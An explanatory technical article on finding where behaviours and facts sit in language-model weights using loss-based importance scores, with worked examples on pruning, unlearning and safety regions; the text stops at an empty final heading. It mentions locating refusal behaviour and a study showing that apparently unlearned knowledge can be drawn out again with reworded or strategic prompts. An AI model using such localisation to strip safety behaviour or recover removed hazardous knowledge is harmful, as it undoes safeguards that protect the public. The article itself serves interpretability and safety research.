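# Localising behaviours and knowledge to neural network parameters with loss on targeted data

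## What it means to locate a behaviour in a network's parameters

A large language model is a neural network that uses a long chain of multiplications and additions to turn a piece of text into a probability for every possible next word. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters, or weights. Training adjusts billions of them, a little at a time, until the model predicts text well, and nobody decides what any one of them is for. Localisation is the attempt to find which parameters are responsible for something a trained model does, such as refusing a harmful request, or for a fact it can supply, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. One family of methods uses the model's prediction error. Researchers choose texts that show the behaviour, measure how well the model predicts them, and estimate how much worse the predictions would be without each parameter.

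Researchers have both scientific and practical reasons to locate behaviours in a network's parameters. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for where an early generation of language models stored facts. On the project's website, Meng and colleagues give two reasons for looking. One is that large networks are hard to understand. The other is that a model may be wrong or biased, or may hold private information, and a developer who knows where the fault is could correct it there. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) also mention freezing the parameters behind safe behaviour to protect it from later training on other tasks.

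Knowledge can also be localised so that it can be removed. Training on the open internet teaches a model synthesis routes in biology and attack techniques in cybersecurity. According to *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), this knowledge shares weights with ordinary academic competence, so methods that remove it by acting on those weights also damage that competence. Developers could instead filter dangerous text out of the training data, but it is hard to identify accurately. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) cite a classifier that catches 98% of hazardous biology text, but only 44% of the text it flags is hazardous, so it discards over 8% of the training data. They propose confining the unwanted knowledge to parameters set aside for it during training, then setting those parameters to zero when training ends.

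### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, an ordered list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from a token's vector and adds the result back to it. The final vector is therefore the starting vector plus the output of every layer. Interpretability researchers call this running total the residual stream. The model computes its prediction for the next token from the last token's final vector.

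Each layer computes with several weight matrices, which are rectangular tables of parameters. Multiplying a vector by a weight matrix gives a new vector, and each of its entries is a weighted sum of the old entries. A matrix that turns 4,000 numbers into 16,000 holds 64 million parameters. GPT-J, a 2021 model that researchers used for much of the early work, has 28 layers and 6 billion parameters.

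Every layer has two blocks. One is the attention block, which moves information from one token to another using several attention heads in parallel. Each head's query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens it draws on and how heavily, while its value and output matrices determine what it takes from them and adds to the current token's vector. In the text "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", the prediction comes from the vector of the final "of", which initially contains no information about the tower, so attention has to move that information there from earlier tokens.

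The other block is the MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, which works on one token's vector at a time. In its plain form it has two matrices, W₁ and W₂ (many recent models add a third, which acts as a gate). Multiplying the incoming vector x by W₁ and applying a simple nonlinear function σ gives a list of activations a₁, a₂ and so on, one for each neuron. W₂ turns these back into a vector of the original length:

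MLP(x) = σ(xW₁)W₂ = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is the i-th row of W₂, called the value vector of neuron i. (Authors who write vectors as columns transpose both matrices, so their value vectors are columns.) Each neuron adds a multiple of its fixed value vector, and the input determines only the multiple. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, describes this as a memory with keys and values, in which W₁ detects a pattern and W₂ writes out what goes with it.

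A network generally doesn't store a fact in a single neuron, such as one that fires only for the Eiffel Tower and whose value vector pushes the prediction towards "Paris". Zhang and colleagues point out that a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction across many of them, so single neurons respond to unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, are more optimistic about neurons and report that a single neuron rarely adds two unrelated concepts at once, but they too find facts distributed over many neurons. This is one reason researchers sometimes score components (whole neurons, heads, layers or directions in a matrix) and sometimes single weights.

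An activation is a number that the network computes anew for each input, whereas a parameter keeps the same value across inputs.

### Loss, ablation and gradient

The loss is a number for how badly the model predicted some text. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, split each example into a prompt and a response and define it as

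L = −log p(response | prompt)

that is, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the response once it has read the prompt. Only the response counts. If it runs to several tokens, the model's probabilities for them multiply and so their losses add up, and the loss on a dataset is the average over its examples. For a sense of scale, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, show a prompt about the Space Needle to which the model gives the answer "Seattle" with probability 0.923. With natural logarithms that is a loss of 0.08. When they blur the tower's name with random noise, the probability drops to 0.001 and the loss climbs to 6.9.

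The direct way to learn whether a parameter matters is to ablate it and measure the loss again. Ablation sets a weight to zero, or replaces a component's output with zero or with its average, and leaves everything else unchanged. Zhang and colleagues say such interventions provide the most rigorous evidence but also require the most computation, because each one needs its own run of the model. Ablating the weights of GPT-J one by one would take six billion runs for a single example.

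Computing the gradient takes less compute than removing each weight in turn and measuring the loss. The gradient contains one slope per parameter, which is the rate at which the loss changes when that parameter alone moves by a tiny amount. One forward and one backward pass through the network produce all the slopes. Multiplying a weight's slope by the weight's distance from zero gives an estimate of what removal would do, and loss-based scores start from this idea. The estimate can be wrong because it assumes that the slope stays the same all the way to zero. It can also miss important weights when the model is almost certain of a fact, because as the probability of "Paris" approaches 1, the slopes shrink towards zero, even for weights whose removal would destroy the answer.

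### Target sets and control sets

The data used to compute a loss define what the researcher is looking for. Meng and colleagues write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, for example (Eiffel Tower, is located in, Paris). A language model takes text as input, so the researcher has to put the fact into words. The prompt could be a statement to complete, "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", or a question, "In which city is the Eiffel Tower?", with "Paris" as the response to either. The loss has the same formula and is computed on the same word in both cases, but the first prompt requires the model to continue a sentence, while the second requires it to recognise a question and answer it.

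Examples like these make up the target set, the data chosen to represent the behaviour or knowledge that the researcher wants to locate. The length of the response also matters. If the answer is the full sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", most of the words in the loss are unrelated to geography. Wei and colleagues had the same problem with refusals of harmful requests, and made two versions of their data, one with the model's entire response and one with only the opening judgement, such as "I am sorry".

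A target set alone would flag far too many weights. To predict "Paris", a model must read English, recognise the name of a landmark and infer that a city should come next, and the weights that do these things will all look important. A control set helps identify these weights because it represents whatever the located parameters should *not* affect. Wei and colleagues used harmful instructions paired with refusals as their target set. Refusing to explain a fraud also takes a good deal of general comprehension, so their control set contained ordinary instructions and answers, with anything about safety filtered out.

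General text could serve as the control for the Eiffel Tower fact, but narrower controls reveal more. If ablating the flagged weights also makes the model fail the prompt about the Louvre, the weights may support the answer "Paris" rather than this fact in particular. Losing the fact that the Colosseum is in Rome would suggest that the weights handle locations in general, and losing the tower's height would suggest that they help the model recognise the tower. CounterFact, the dataset that Meng and colleagues built for testing edits, includes some of these checks. Hase and colleagues give the example "Paris is located in France", which comes with the rewording "is situated in" and with Marseille as a neighbouring subject whose answer should not change.

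### The procedure, and what it has to prove

Methods differ in what they score and how, but most follow the same course.

1. Choose a target set and a control set. They can be small: Li and colleagues list 128 examples for a method that scores single weights and 200 for one that scores neurons.
2. Run the model on the target set and give every parameter or component an importance score, a number that estimates how much it matters there. Do the same with the control set.
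3. Apply a threshold, for instance the top 1% of scores in each weight matrix. What passes is the flagged set. Often the researcher then strikes out whatever also scores high on the control set.
4. Validate the flagged set by ablating, freezing or retraining it, and compare what happens to the target behaviour with what happens to everything else.

A threshold such as the top 1% of scores always selects some parameters, even for a behaviour that depends equally on the whole network, so the selected set is not by itself evidence that the behaviour is local. That evidence has to come from validation, where the obvious comparison is with an equal number of randomly chosen parameters.

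Li and colleagues set three conditions for calling a set of parameters a safety region. Changing the region should change the model's safety behaviour (reliability) and leave its other abilities alone (locality). The third condition, which they call convergent identifiability and which researchers had mostly not checked, is that different datasets for the same behaviour should lead to the same parameters. In the Eiffel Tower example, the statement and the question should lead to the same weights. Terms vary between authors. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which describes a tool for exploring and editing facts in models, uses "locality" for an edit that touches only a small subset of parameters, and "specificity" for one that changes only the intended fact.

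### Reading, intervening and updating

A fact can be "localised" in a network in three senses, each of which needs its own kind of evidence. In the representational sense, someone can read the fact from a few units. In the causal sense, interfering with a few units changes the model's behaviour. In the editable sense, updating a few parameters changes the model's stored knowledge.

To show representational localisation, a researcher might record the activations of a few neurons while the model processes text about landmarks, then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict each landmark's city from those activations. Probing doesn't change the model, and a good probe shows only that the information is present. The model might not use it, since, as Zhang and colleagues note, a later layer can cancel a strong signal from an earlier one.

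Causal localisation requires an intervention. Meng and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 1,000 factual statements and added noise to its representation of the subject's name in each. The probability of the right answer fell by 18.6 percentage points on average. They then restored one internal vector at a time to its original value. Restoring the vector at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, raised the probability by 8.7 points. This is good evidence that information about the subject passes through that point, but it doesn't show which weights produced the activations there. A probe may also fail to find the answer in a causally important unit. For example, a unit might be essential for recognising the name "Eiffel Tower" but contain no information about Paris.

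For editable localisation the test is an update. Meng and colleagues changed a single MLP matrix in GPT-J so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The change carried over to other wordings: given a prompt about travelling there from Berlin, the model treated Rome as the destination. (The update is small in a particular sense. It alters the matrix along one direction only, but it may touch every weight in it.)

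A successful edit does not show that the fact was stored in the edited matrix, because every layer adds to the same running total, and a strong new contribution from one place can outweigh an old association that survives somewhere else. Hase and colleagues found that the success of such edits was almost unrelated to where tracing had located the fact. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2024) gives an example in which edits at random locations do as well as changing the full model. Conversely, a place that matters greatly for recalling the Eiffel Tower's city, or from which a probe can read that city, may be a poor place to edit if the model uses the same weights for many other landmarks.

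Removing knowledge requires that the old knowledge be gone, whereas correcting a fact may only require that the model give the new answer. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which standard tests could suggest that a model had forgotten something, while changed questions and strategic prompts suggested otherwise. Shone and Dunlap examined models after several kinds of unlearning (training meant to remove specified knowledge) and conclude that most of the methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

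Scores computed from the loss fit the causal sense of locating a behaviour. A parameter's score is a prediction of how ablating that parameter would change the loss on the chosen data, and actually ablating it can show that the prediction is wrong.

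## How loss on a chosen dataset becomes a score for each weight

Nearly all loss-based scores start from the same approximation. Take a single weight w, hold all the others fixed, and let L(w) be the loss on an example as w varies. The gradient g is the slope of this curve at the weight's trained value, and the curvature h is the rate at which the slope itself changes. A Taylor expansion, the standard way to approximate a smooth function near a known point, then estimates what happens to the loss when the weight moves by an amount d:

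L(w + d) − L(w) ≈ g·d + ½·h·d²

Ablation moves the weight from w to zero, so d = −w, and the estimated change in the loss is

−w·g + ½·h·w²

The scores differ mainly in which part of this expression they keep and how they obtain it.

### The first-order score

Dropping the curvature term leaves −w·g. Its absolute value, |w·g|, is a common importance score that comes from pruning, the practice of deleting weights to make a network smaller and able to run with less compute. In *SNIP*, Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018) multiplied each weight w by a switch c, so that changing c from 1 to 0 removes the weight. They let the switches vary continuously and computed the slope of the loss with respect to each one, which avoids having to remove the weights one at a time. At c = 1 this slope is w·g, as *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) shows in one line.

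The absolute value hides whether a weight helps or hurts. Removing a weight should raise the loss if −w·g is positive and lower it if −w·g is negative. Lee and colleagues ignored the sign because they pruned networks before training, when a weight that currently raises the loss may still learn something useful. That reason doesn't apply to a trained model, but researchers who look for behaviours mostly keep the absolute value. A weight that works against refusals can therefore score as high as one that produces them. *Hierarchical Safety Realignment* (Li, Yi and colleagues, 2025) identifies weights that reduce safety in models that take both images and text.

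A model with a single weight illustrates another problem. Its prediction is w·x, with w = 2 and x = 1, and its loss is ½(prediction − y)², where y is the correct answer. The gradient with respect to w is then 2 − y, and the curvature is 1.

For an example with y = 2, the prediction is perfect and the gradient is 0, so the first-order score is 0. But ablating the weight changes the prediction to 0 and raises the loss from 0 to 2.

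Two examples, one with y = 3 and one with y = 1, have gradients of −1 and +1. If a researcher averages the gradients first, they cancel, and the score is again 0. If the researcher computes |w·g| for each example and then averages, the score is 2. Ablating the weight raises the loss by 4 when y = 3, from 0.5 to 4.5, and leaves it at 0.5 when y = 1. The average change happens to equal the score of 2, but |w·g| is the same for both examples even though ablation changes the loss on only one of them.

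Gradients from different examples can cancel in a language model. A weight that pushes every prediction towards "Paris" lowers the loss on a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and raises it on one about the Colosseum, so its average gradient over a target set of mixed landmarks could be close to zero. Li, Yi and colleagues, following Wei and colleagues, multiply the weight by its gradient on each example and take the absolute value before averaging. Citalamangalam Kumaran, Parakkal Unni and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity-Aware Machine Unlearning*, compute one gradient for the whole dataset and take the absolute value of its product with the weight. The two methods could therefore flag different weights on the same data. Averaging first takes less computation, because an ordinary backward pass over a batch returns only the average gradient. The example-by-example method still allows some cancellation,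 since the gradients from the separate tokens of a response are added together before the absolute value is taken.

Researchers are still developing scores that combine a model's weights with its first-order gradients, such as the one Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) propose in *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*.

### Curvature and the Fisher score

With the curvature term included, the formula gives the true change in loss in all three cases of the one-weight example. For y = 2 it gives 0 + ½·1·4 = 2, for y = 3 it gives 2 + 2 = 4, and for y = 1 it gives −2 + 2 = 0. These values are exact because this loss is quadratic in w, so a second-order expansion has no error.

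Pruning research used curvature long before it used |w·g|. Optimal Brain Damage, from 1989, scores each weight by ½·h·w². It leaves out the gradient term because it assumes training has reached a minimum, where the slopes are zero, and it treats each weight separately. The later Optimal Brain Surgeon instead uses w² divided by twice the weight's diagonal entry in the *inverse* of the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives. This estimates how much the loss would rise if the weight were removed and the remaining weights adjusted to compensate. As Lee and colleagues point out, the Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so it can't be computed in full for a large network. For GPT-J's six billion parameters, it would have 3.6 × 10¹⁹ entries.

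The Fisher score is a cheaper substitute. For each weight it is the average of the squared gradient over a dataset:

F = average of g² over the examples

*Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2023) uses the average squared gradient, or Fisher score, because near a minimum it can approximate the curvature while needing only first derivatives. Squaring also prevents positive and negative gradients from cancelling. In the one-weight example, the gradients −1 and +1 have an average square of 1, which equals the true curvature, and ½·F·w² gives 2, the true average change in loss. But on the single example with y = 2, the Fisher score is 0 although the curvature is still 1. The approximation works when the model's errors are about as large as the uncertainty in its predictions implies, which is not the case for a target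 set of facts that the model predicts perfectly.

Foster and colleagues compare the values of F directly, without multiplying by w², so their score measures how sensitive the loss is to a small change in a weight rather than to its removal. A weight of 0.001 and a weight of 2 can have equal Fisher scores, though zeroing the smaller one would hardly matter. Fisher scores also depend on the arbitrary scale of each matrix, so comparing them across matrices partly compares those scales. For example, multiplying an attention head's value matrix by 10 and dividing its output matrix by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged, but it divides the Fisher scores in the value matrix by 100 and multiplies those in the output matrix by 100. The product w·g stays the same in both matrices.

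### Following the gradient all the way to zero

Even the second-order formula can be far off for language models, because their losses are not parabolic. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and gives the right one probability 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ), which is 0.999 when the weight w is 7. Setting w to zero reduces the probability to 0.5 and raises the loss by 0.69. The first-order estimate of the rise is 0.006, and adding the curvature term increases it to only 0.03, because the slope and the curvature are both small when the model is nearly certain.

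Integrated gradients avoid the problem by averaging the slope at many points between zero and the current value. In the two-answer example, the average of 20 evenly spaced slopes, multiplied by w, gives 0.61, close to the true 0.69. When only one quantity varies, the result is exact in the limit of infinitely many steps, because integrating the slope along a path gives the total change.

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, applied the technique to BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks. They scored the activations of MLP neurons instead of single weights, and used the probability of the correct answer instead of the loss. For a prompt such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", they scaled a neuron's activation from zero up to its normal value in 20 steps and added up the gradients of the probability of "Dublin":

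score = a · (average slope of the probability as the activation goes from 0 to a)

where a is the neuron's normal activation. The procedure took 13.3 seconds per fact, with nine prompts for each. BERT's 12 layers have 36,864 such neurons, so that speed is plausible only if each run scales many neurons together. In that case a neuron's score also depends on what its neighbours do at reduced strength, and it no longer equals the effect of ablating that neuron alone.

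Dai and colleagues kept the neurons whose score was more than 0.2 times the highest score for the prompt. Of these, they kept only the ones that recurred across differently worded prompts for the same fact, because they expected neurons for grammar or particular words to change with the wording. They started by requiring a neuron to appear for 70% of the prompts, then adjusted this figure until each relation had between two and five neurons per fact on average. Their finding of about four neurons per fact is therefore largely a result of this adjustment, and is weak evidence of how many neurons a fact needs.

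Later versions change the starting point or the quantity measured. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) starts from a baseline value that need not be zero. *SIMU* (Agarwal, Pamnani and Hakkani-Tur, 2025) replaces the probability with the loss on question-and-answer pairs that a model should forget. This reverses the sign of the score, because a neuron that supports an answer raises the answer's probability but lowers its loss. SIMU's published formula keeps the neurons with the largest positive scores, so it would select neurons that make the answers less likely, unless the code flips the sign.

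### Masks learned by optimisation

Another approach is to train a switch for each component, a number between 0 and 1 that scales the component's contribution. The researcher freezes the model's weights and adjusts the switches by gradient descent. A penalty or a fixed limit pushes most switches to 0, and the components whose switches stay on form the flagged set.

*Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) states the general problem as finding the part C of the full network G that minimises the average difference between their output probabilities on the target set. C must leave out at least a fraction s of G's components, which are whole weight matrices and the connections between them. Because C is compared with G's outputs, not with the correct answers, a good C also reproduces G's mistakes.

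A learned mask finds a set of components that is *sufficient* to produce the behaviour when the rest are off, whereas ablation finds components that are *necessary* while the rest are on. If two components can each supply "Paris" on their own, a mask penalised for size will keep one of them, and which one may depend on chance. Ablating either alone will have little effect, so both will get low scores. Because the mask is optimised over all components together, it can account for combinations that scoring them one at a time misses.

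### Wanda, which uses outputs instead of loss

Researchers who localise safety behaviour often use Wanda alongside SNIP. In their comparison of safety regions, Li and colleagues explain that SNIP measures importance by the change in the loss, while Wanda measures it by the change in output, meaning the output of one weight matrix, not of the whole model.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, introduced Wanda with a neuron that adds up two inputs, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Pruning by size would delete the smaller weight. But if x₁ is usually far larger than x₂, the smaller weight w₁ may contribute more. They therefore multiply the size of a weight by the size of its input:

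score of weight (i, j) = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖

where ‖Xⱼ‖ is the square root of the sum of squares of input j over all tokens in the dataset. Removing the weight changes output i by Wᵢⱼ·Xⱼ at each token, so the score is exactly the size of that change. Sun and colleagues show that its square is what remains of a curvature-based score after ignoring interactions between inputs. In effect, Wanda applies Optimal Brain Damage to each neuron's own output instead of to the loss of the whole model.

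Wanda's score does not depend on the correct answer, so in the one-weight example it is 2 whether y is 1, 2 or 3. It succeeds on y = 2, where the gradient score fails, but it would also be 2 if the weight made every prediction worse. In a language model, the responses in the target set affect the scores only as input to the model. Wei and colleagues, and later Li, Yi and colleagues, compute the input sizes on the response tokens alone, which ties the scores more closely to refusals. A high score still shows only that a weight strongly affects its matrix's output while the model processes a refusal.

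### Contrasting the target set with the control set

Foster and colleagues point out that zeroing every parameter with a Fisher score above zero on the forget set would ruin the model, since most parameters probably have such a score. Researchers use several rules to combine these scores with those from the control set.

*Set difference* takes the top q% of weights on the target set and removes any that are also in the top p% on the control set. Li and colleagues apply it within each weight matrix, for example with the top 1% for safety and the top 2% for general ability. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues test rules that use the scores themselves, where s_f is the score on the forget set and s_r the score on the retain set:

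- clamped difference: s_f − s_r, or 0 if that is negative
- weighted difference: k·s_f − s_r, or 0 if that is negative, for a chosen factor k
- ratio: s_f divided by s_r (plus a tiny constant to prevent division by zero)

The rules can disagree sharply. Suppose that four weights have the target and control scores in the first columns of this table.

| Weight | Target score | Control score | Clamped difference | Weighted difference, k = 2 | Ratio |
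|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 200 |
| D | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |

The clamped difference ranks B first, the weighted difference ranks A first, and the ratio ranks C first. Removing the top two weights on the control set from the top two on the target set leaves only B. Weight A is important for almost everything, and C is nearly specific to the target but has little effect on it. A ratio gives high scores to weights like C, whose control score is close to zero, even when that value is mostly noise from a small control set. As k grows, the ranking from the weighted difference approaches a ranking by the target score alone.

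The difference rules also depend on the scale of the scores. Doubling every target score, which could happen because the target responses are longer, turns the clamped difference into the weighted difference with k = 2. The doubling doesn't change the order of the ratios or which weights are in either top group.

Selective Synaptic Dampening, a method from Foster and colleagues, selects a parameter when its Fisher score on the forget set is more than α times its score on the full training data. They use the full training data instead of the retain set so that they can compute those scores once and reuse them for later requests to forget. They then shrink each selected parameter in proportion to the imbalance instead of zeroing it, so a parameter barely over the threshold shrinks less than one far beyond it. With their protection setting λ at 1, a parameter ten times as important for the forget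 set as for the full training data shrinks to a tenth of its value.

Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues tested their rules on an image classifier and looked for damage to its performance on the retained images most similar to the forgotten ones. They matched each forgotten image to the retained image of the same class that was closest in the model's internal representation, which gave 4,575 distinct neighbours. Taking the control scores into account reduced the damage on these neighbours in all eleven experimental settings.

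### WAGLE's combination of two gradients

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, derive a contrast from the mathematics of unlearning instead of comparing two finished scores. They consider a model whose weights minimise the loss on the retain set. If someone rescales one weight slightly, the minimum moves. Their score estimates how the loss used for forgetting changes once the weights have adjusted to this new minimum. With a first-order expansion and several simplifications, the score for a weight becomes

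w·g_f − (1/γ)·g_r·g_f

where g_f and g_r are the gradients of the forget and retain losses and γ is a setting. The first term is SNIP's score with its sign, computed on the forget loss. The second term represents the effect on the retained data. The derivation replaces the Hessian of the retain loss with the single number γ for every weight, which assumes that all weights have the same curvature and that none interact. It also assumes a small change to the weight, whereas ablation removes it entirely.

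What the score measures depends on γ. Jia and colleagues set it to 10⁻⁶ for forgetting invented authors and for forgetting hazardous knowledge, 10⁴ for forgetting the Harry Potter books, and 10⁶ for reducing toxic text. When γ is 10⁶, the retain term is normally negligible and the score is close to plain w·g_f. When γ is 10⁻⁶, the retain term is larger than the first for any weight whose retain gradient exceeds a millionth of the weight's own size. The score is then roughly the product of the two gradients, and because Jia and colleagues rank by absolute value, weights that matter to *both* datasets tend to rank highest. The ratio and difference rules are designed to exclude those weights. Weights where forgetting and retaining conflict may be sensible ones to adjust carefully during unlearning, but a high WAGLE score is not evidence that a weight is used only for the forgotten knowledge.

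The forget loss also depends on the unlearning method. Some methods lower the probability of the original answer, and others train the model to answer "I don't know". These losses have different gradients, so the flagged weights can differ even for the same forget set.

Jia and colleagues tested the flagged weights by letting unlearning change only those. On the invented authors, they averaged several measures of forgetting into a score from 0 to 1, and did the same for the abilities that should survive. With a method called negative preference optimisation, updating randomly chosen weights gave 0.955 for forgetting and 0.42 for surviving ability. WAGLE's weights gave 0.960 and 0.62, and updating all weights gave 0.958 and 0.56. WAGLE's selection therefore protected other abilities much better than random selection did, but barely affected forgetting. With a simpler method based on the difference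 between the two losses, WAGLE's weights gave 0.535 for forgetting, against 0.495 for random weights, with little difference in ability. Selecting the largest weights or those with the highest Wanda scores barely changed the model, giving forgetting scores of 0.25 and 0.28 against 0.24 before any unlearning. Random selection is therefore a much harder baseline to beat than selection by size, which suggests that many different sets of weights work for unlearning.

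### Weights that back each other up, and weights that interact

All the single-weight scores can miss weights that back each other up, and better approximation would not fix this. Suppose a prediction is the larger of two weights, w₁ and w₂, both weights are 2, and the right answer is 2. Removing either weight changes nothing, because the other still supplies the answer, so even exact ablation of one weight at a time would give each a score of zero. Yet removing both raises the loss by 2. Chen and colleagues compare redundant components of this kind to an "OR gate", a circuit that is on when either of its inputs is on.

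Interactions also occur without full redundancy. The second-order formula for removing a whole set of weights includes a term for every pair:

change ≈ −(sum of wᵢ·gᵢ) + ½·(sum of hᵢⱼ·wᵢ·wⱼ over all i and j)

Let the prediction be w₁ + w₂ and the right answer 2, with the same squared loss as before. If both weights are 1, removing either one raises the loss by 0.5, so the single effects add up to 1, but removing both raises it by 2. If instead w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, the prediction is again correct. Removing w₁ alone raises the loss by 4.5 and removing w₂ alone raises it by 0.5, but removing both raises it by only 2, because much of w₁'s contribution was offsetting w₂. Adding up the scores of a flagged set can therefore underestimate or overestimate how much removing the set changes the loss. The off-diagonal entries of the Hessian describe these interactions between pairs of weights, but most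 scores ignore them. They become important for methods that look for directions in a weight matrix instead of single weights.

Researchers can reduce the problem by removing weights in stages and scoring again after each removal, since a backup weight gets a larger gradient once the main one is gone. Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2024) do this for image classifiers in *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*. For each image to be forgotten, their method finds the channel (a group of weights that produces one feature) with the largest total of |w·g|, resets it, and repeats until the classifier gets the image wrong. It then combines the channels found for all the images. This is much slower than the alternative they compare it with, which scores every weight once on batches of images.

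Further training can also make a score out of date. Chen and colleagues tracked the components behind several tasks while fine-tuning two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The important components changed during training, more in the attention blocks than in the MLPs, even for tasks the models already did well. A developer who freezes the flagged weights before fine-tuning may therefore be protecting parts that the model would otherwise have stopped using.

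### Where to apply the threshold

Researchers must also decide whether to compare scores across the whole network or within each layer or weight matrix. Lee and colleagues use one cut-off for the entire network, so some layers can keep many weights and others very few. Citalamangalam Kumaran and colleagues also select neurons from all layers, stopping when the selected neurons hold 30% of the parameters. Li and colleagues take the highest-scoring share of the weights in each matrix. SIMU keeps the neurons in each layer whose score exceeds a set fraction of that layer's highest score. *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) describes a variant of Selective Synaptic Dampening that divides each parameter's ratio by the largest ratio in its layer.

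A threshold set within each matrix flags the same percentage of weights in every matrix, so the flagged weights cannot show whether a behaviour is concentrated in particular layers. A single threshold over the whole model can show this, but differences in scale between layers affect it more.

Sun and colleagues measured how much pruning is affected by whether weights' scores are compared across a whole layer or only within each row, meaning among the weights that feed the same output. They deleted half of the weights in LLaMA-7B, a language model from 2023, and measured its perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is another way to express the average loss per token, and lower is better. The intact model had a perplexity of 5.68. Pruning with Wanda scores raised it to 7.95 when scores were compared across a layer and 7.26 when they were compared within rows. When weights were ranked by size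 alone, comparing within rows instead of across a layer reduced perplexity from 17.29 to 13.41. They did not find this advantage in their image classifiers.

The Wanda paper also compared weights within groups that share the same *input*. Every weight in such a group has the same ‖Xⱼ‖, so Wanda's ranking depends only on the weights' sizes. All the scores tested then selected the same weights and gave a perplexity of 8.86. The dataset did not affect which weights were removed, although it still appeared in the formula. This grouping would be useless for localisation, because a target set of refusals and a target set of recipes would flag identical weights.

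### What the scores cost

Wanda takes the least computation of these methods because it needs no gradients. For LLaMA-7B, Sun and colleagues report that calculating the scores takes 0.54 seconds after the model has processed the data, against 203 seconds for SparseGPT, a method that approximates the inverse Hessian within each layer. Wanda also needs little data. With a single text sample, the pruned model had a perplexity of 7.66, compared with 7.26 for the usual 128 samples. This is reassuring for pruning, but it suggests that much of Wanda's ranking does not depend on the particular text.

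First-order scores add a backward pass. Taking the absolute value for each example separately requires 128 gradients for 128 examples, as do Fisher scores. Integrated gradients with 20 steps would need 2,560, even if each run scaled all the relevant neurons together. Learned masks need a training run for every target set, and often several to find a suitable sparsity. Exact ablation of every weight in a large model takes far more compute than any of these methods, but researchers can exactly ablate a sample of weights, or all the weights of a much smaller model, and compare the results with the scores.

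## Measuring the effect of single weights directly

In a small enough model, researchers can measure how removing a weight changes the loss instead of estimating it. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) at Anthropic did this with a one-layer transformer of 2.9 million parameters in *Characterizing Interference Weights in a Tiny Language Model*. They wanted to know which connections in a trained network are useful and which are side effects of packing many connections into few numbers.

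The side effects have a geometric cause. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, trained a very small network to pass 100 features through a vector of 20 numbers. A hundred directions can't all be perpendicular in 20 dimensions, so each feature overlaps a little with others, and the network acquires connections between unrelated features, which Olah and colleagues call interference weights. When they trained the network twice from different random starting points, the useful connections were strongly positive both times, but the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other.

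### From 2.9 million parameters to 331 million virtual weights

In the one-layer transformer, the residual stream is a vector of 256 numbers and the vocabulary has 4,096 tokens. Each token has an embedding, the vector that enters the residual stream when the model reads the token. It also has an output vector, which the model uses to compute the token's logit, the raw score that determines its probability of coming next. If the current token is "IN", its embedding contributes directly to the logit of "E". The size of this contribution is the dot product of the embedding of "IN" and the output vector of "E", which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. Turner and colleagues call such a number a virtual weight. The model doesn't store it, but it has the same value in every text.

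The context is up to 1,024 tokens long, and each position also has a vector, so there are 5,120 possible inputs and 4,096 outputs. About 2.1 million stored parameters and a fixed formula for the positions determine all 21 million direct connections between them. The connections can't all take their ideal values, because 256 dimensions are too few.

The MLP needs an extra step because its neurons each respond to unrelated things. Turner and colleagues trained a transcoder, a separate network that approximates the MLP using 4,096 features that are easier to interpret. They added the transcoder's errors back in, so the model with the transcoder gives exactly the same outputs as the original. This rewritten model has six families of virtual weights.

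| Connection | Dimensions | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input to output token | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Input to transcoder feature | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Transcoder feature to output token | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Input to output token, through one of four attention heads | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Input to transcoder feature, through one of four attention heads | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
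| How strongly one input attends to another, in each of four heads | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 million |

Ablating a virtual weight does not correspond to any edit of the stored parameters. Changing one of the 256 numbers in the embedding of "IN" alters thousands of virtual weights at once, so a developer can't remove a harmful virtual weight just by deleting a parameter.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

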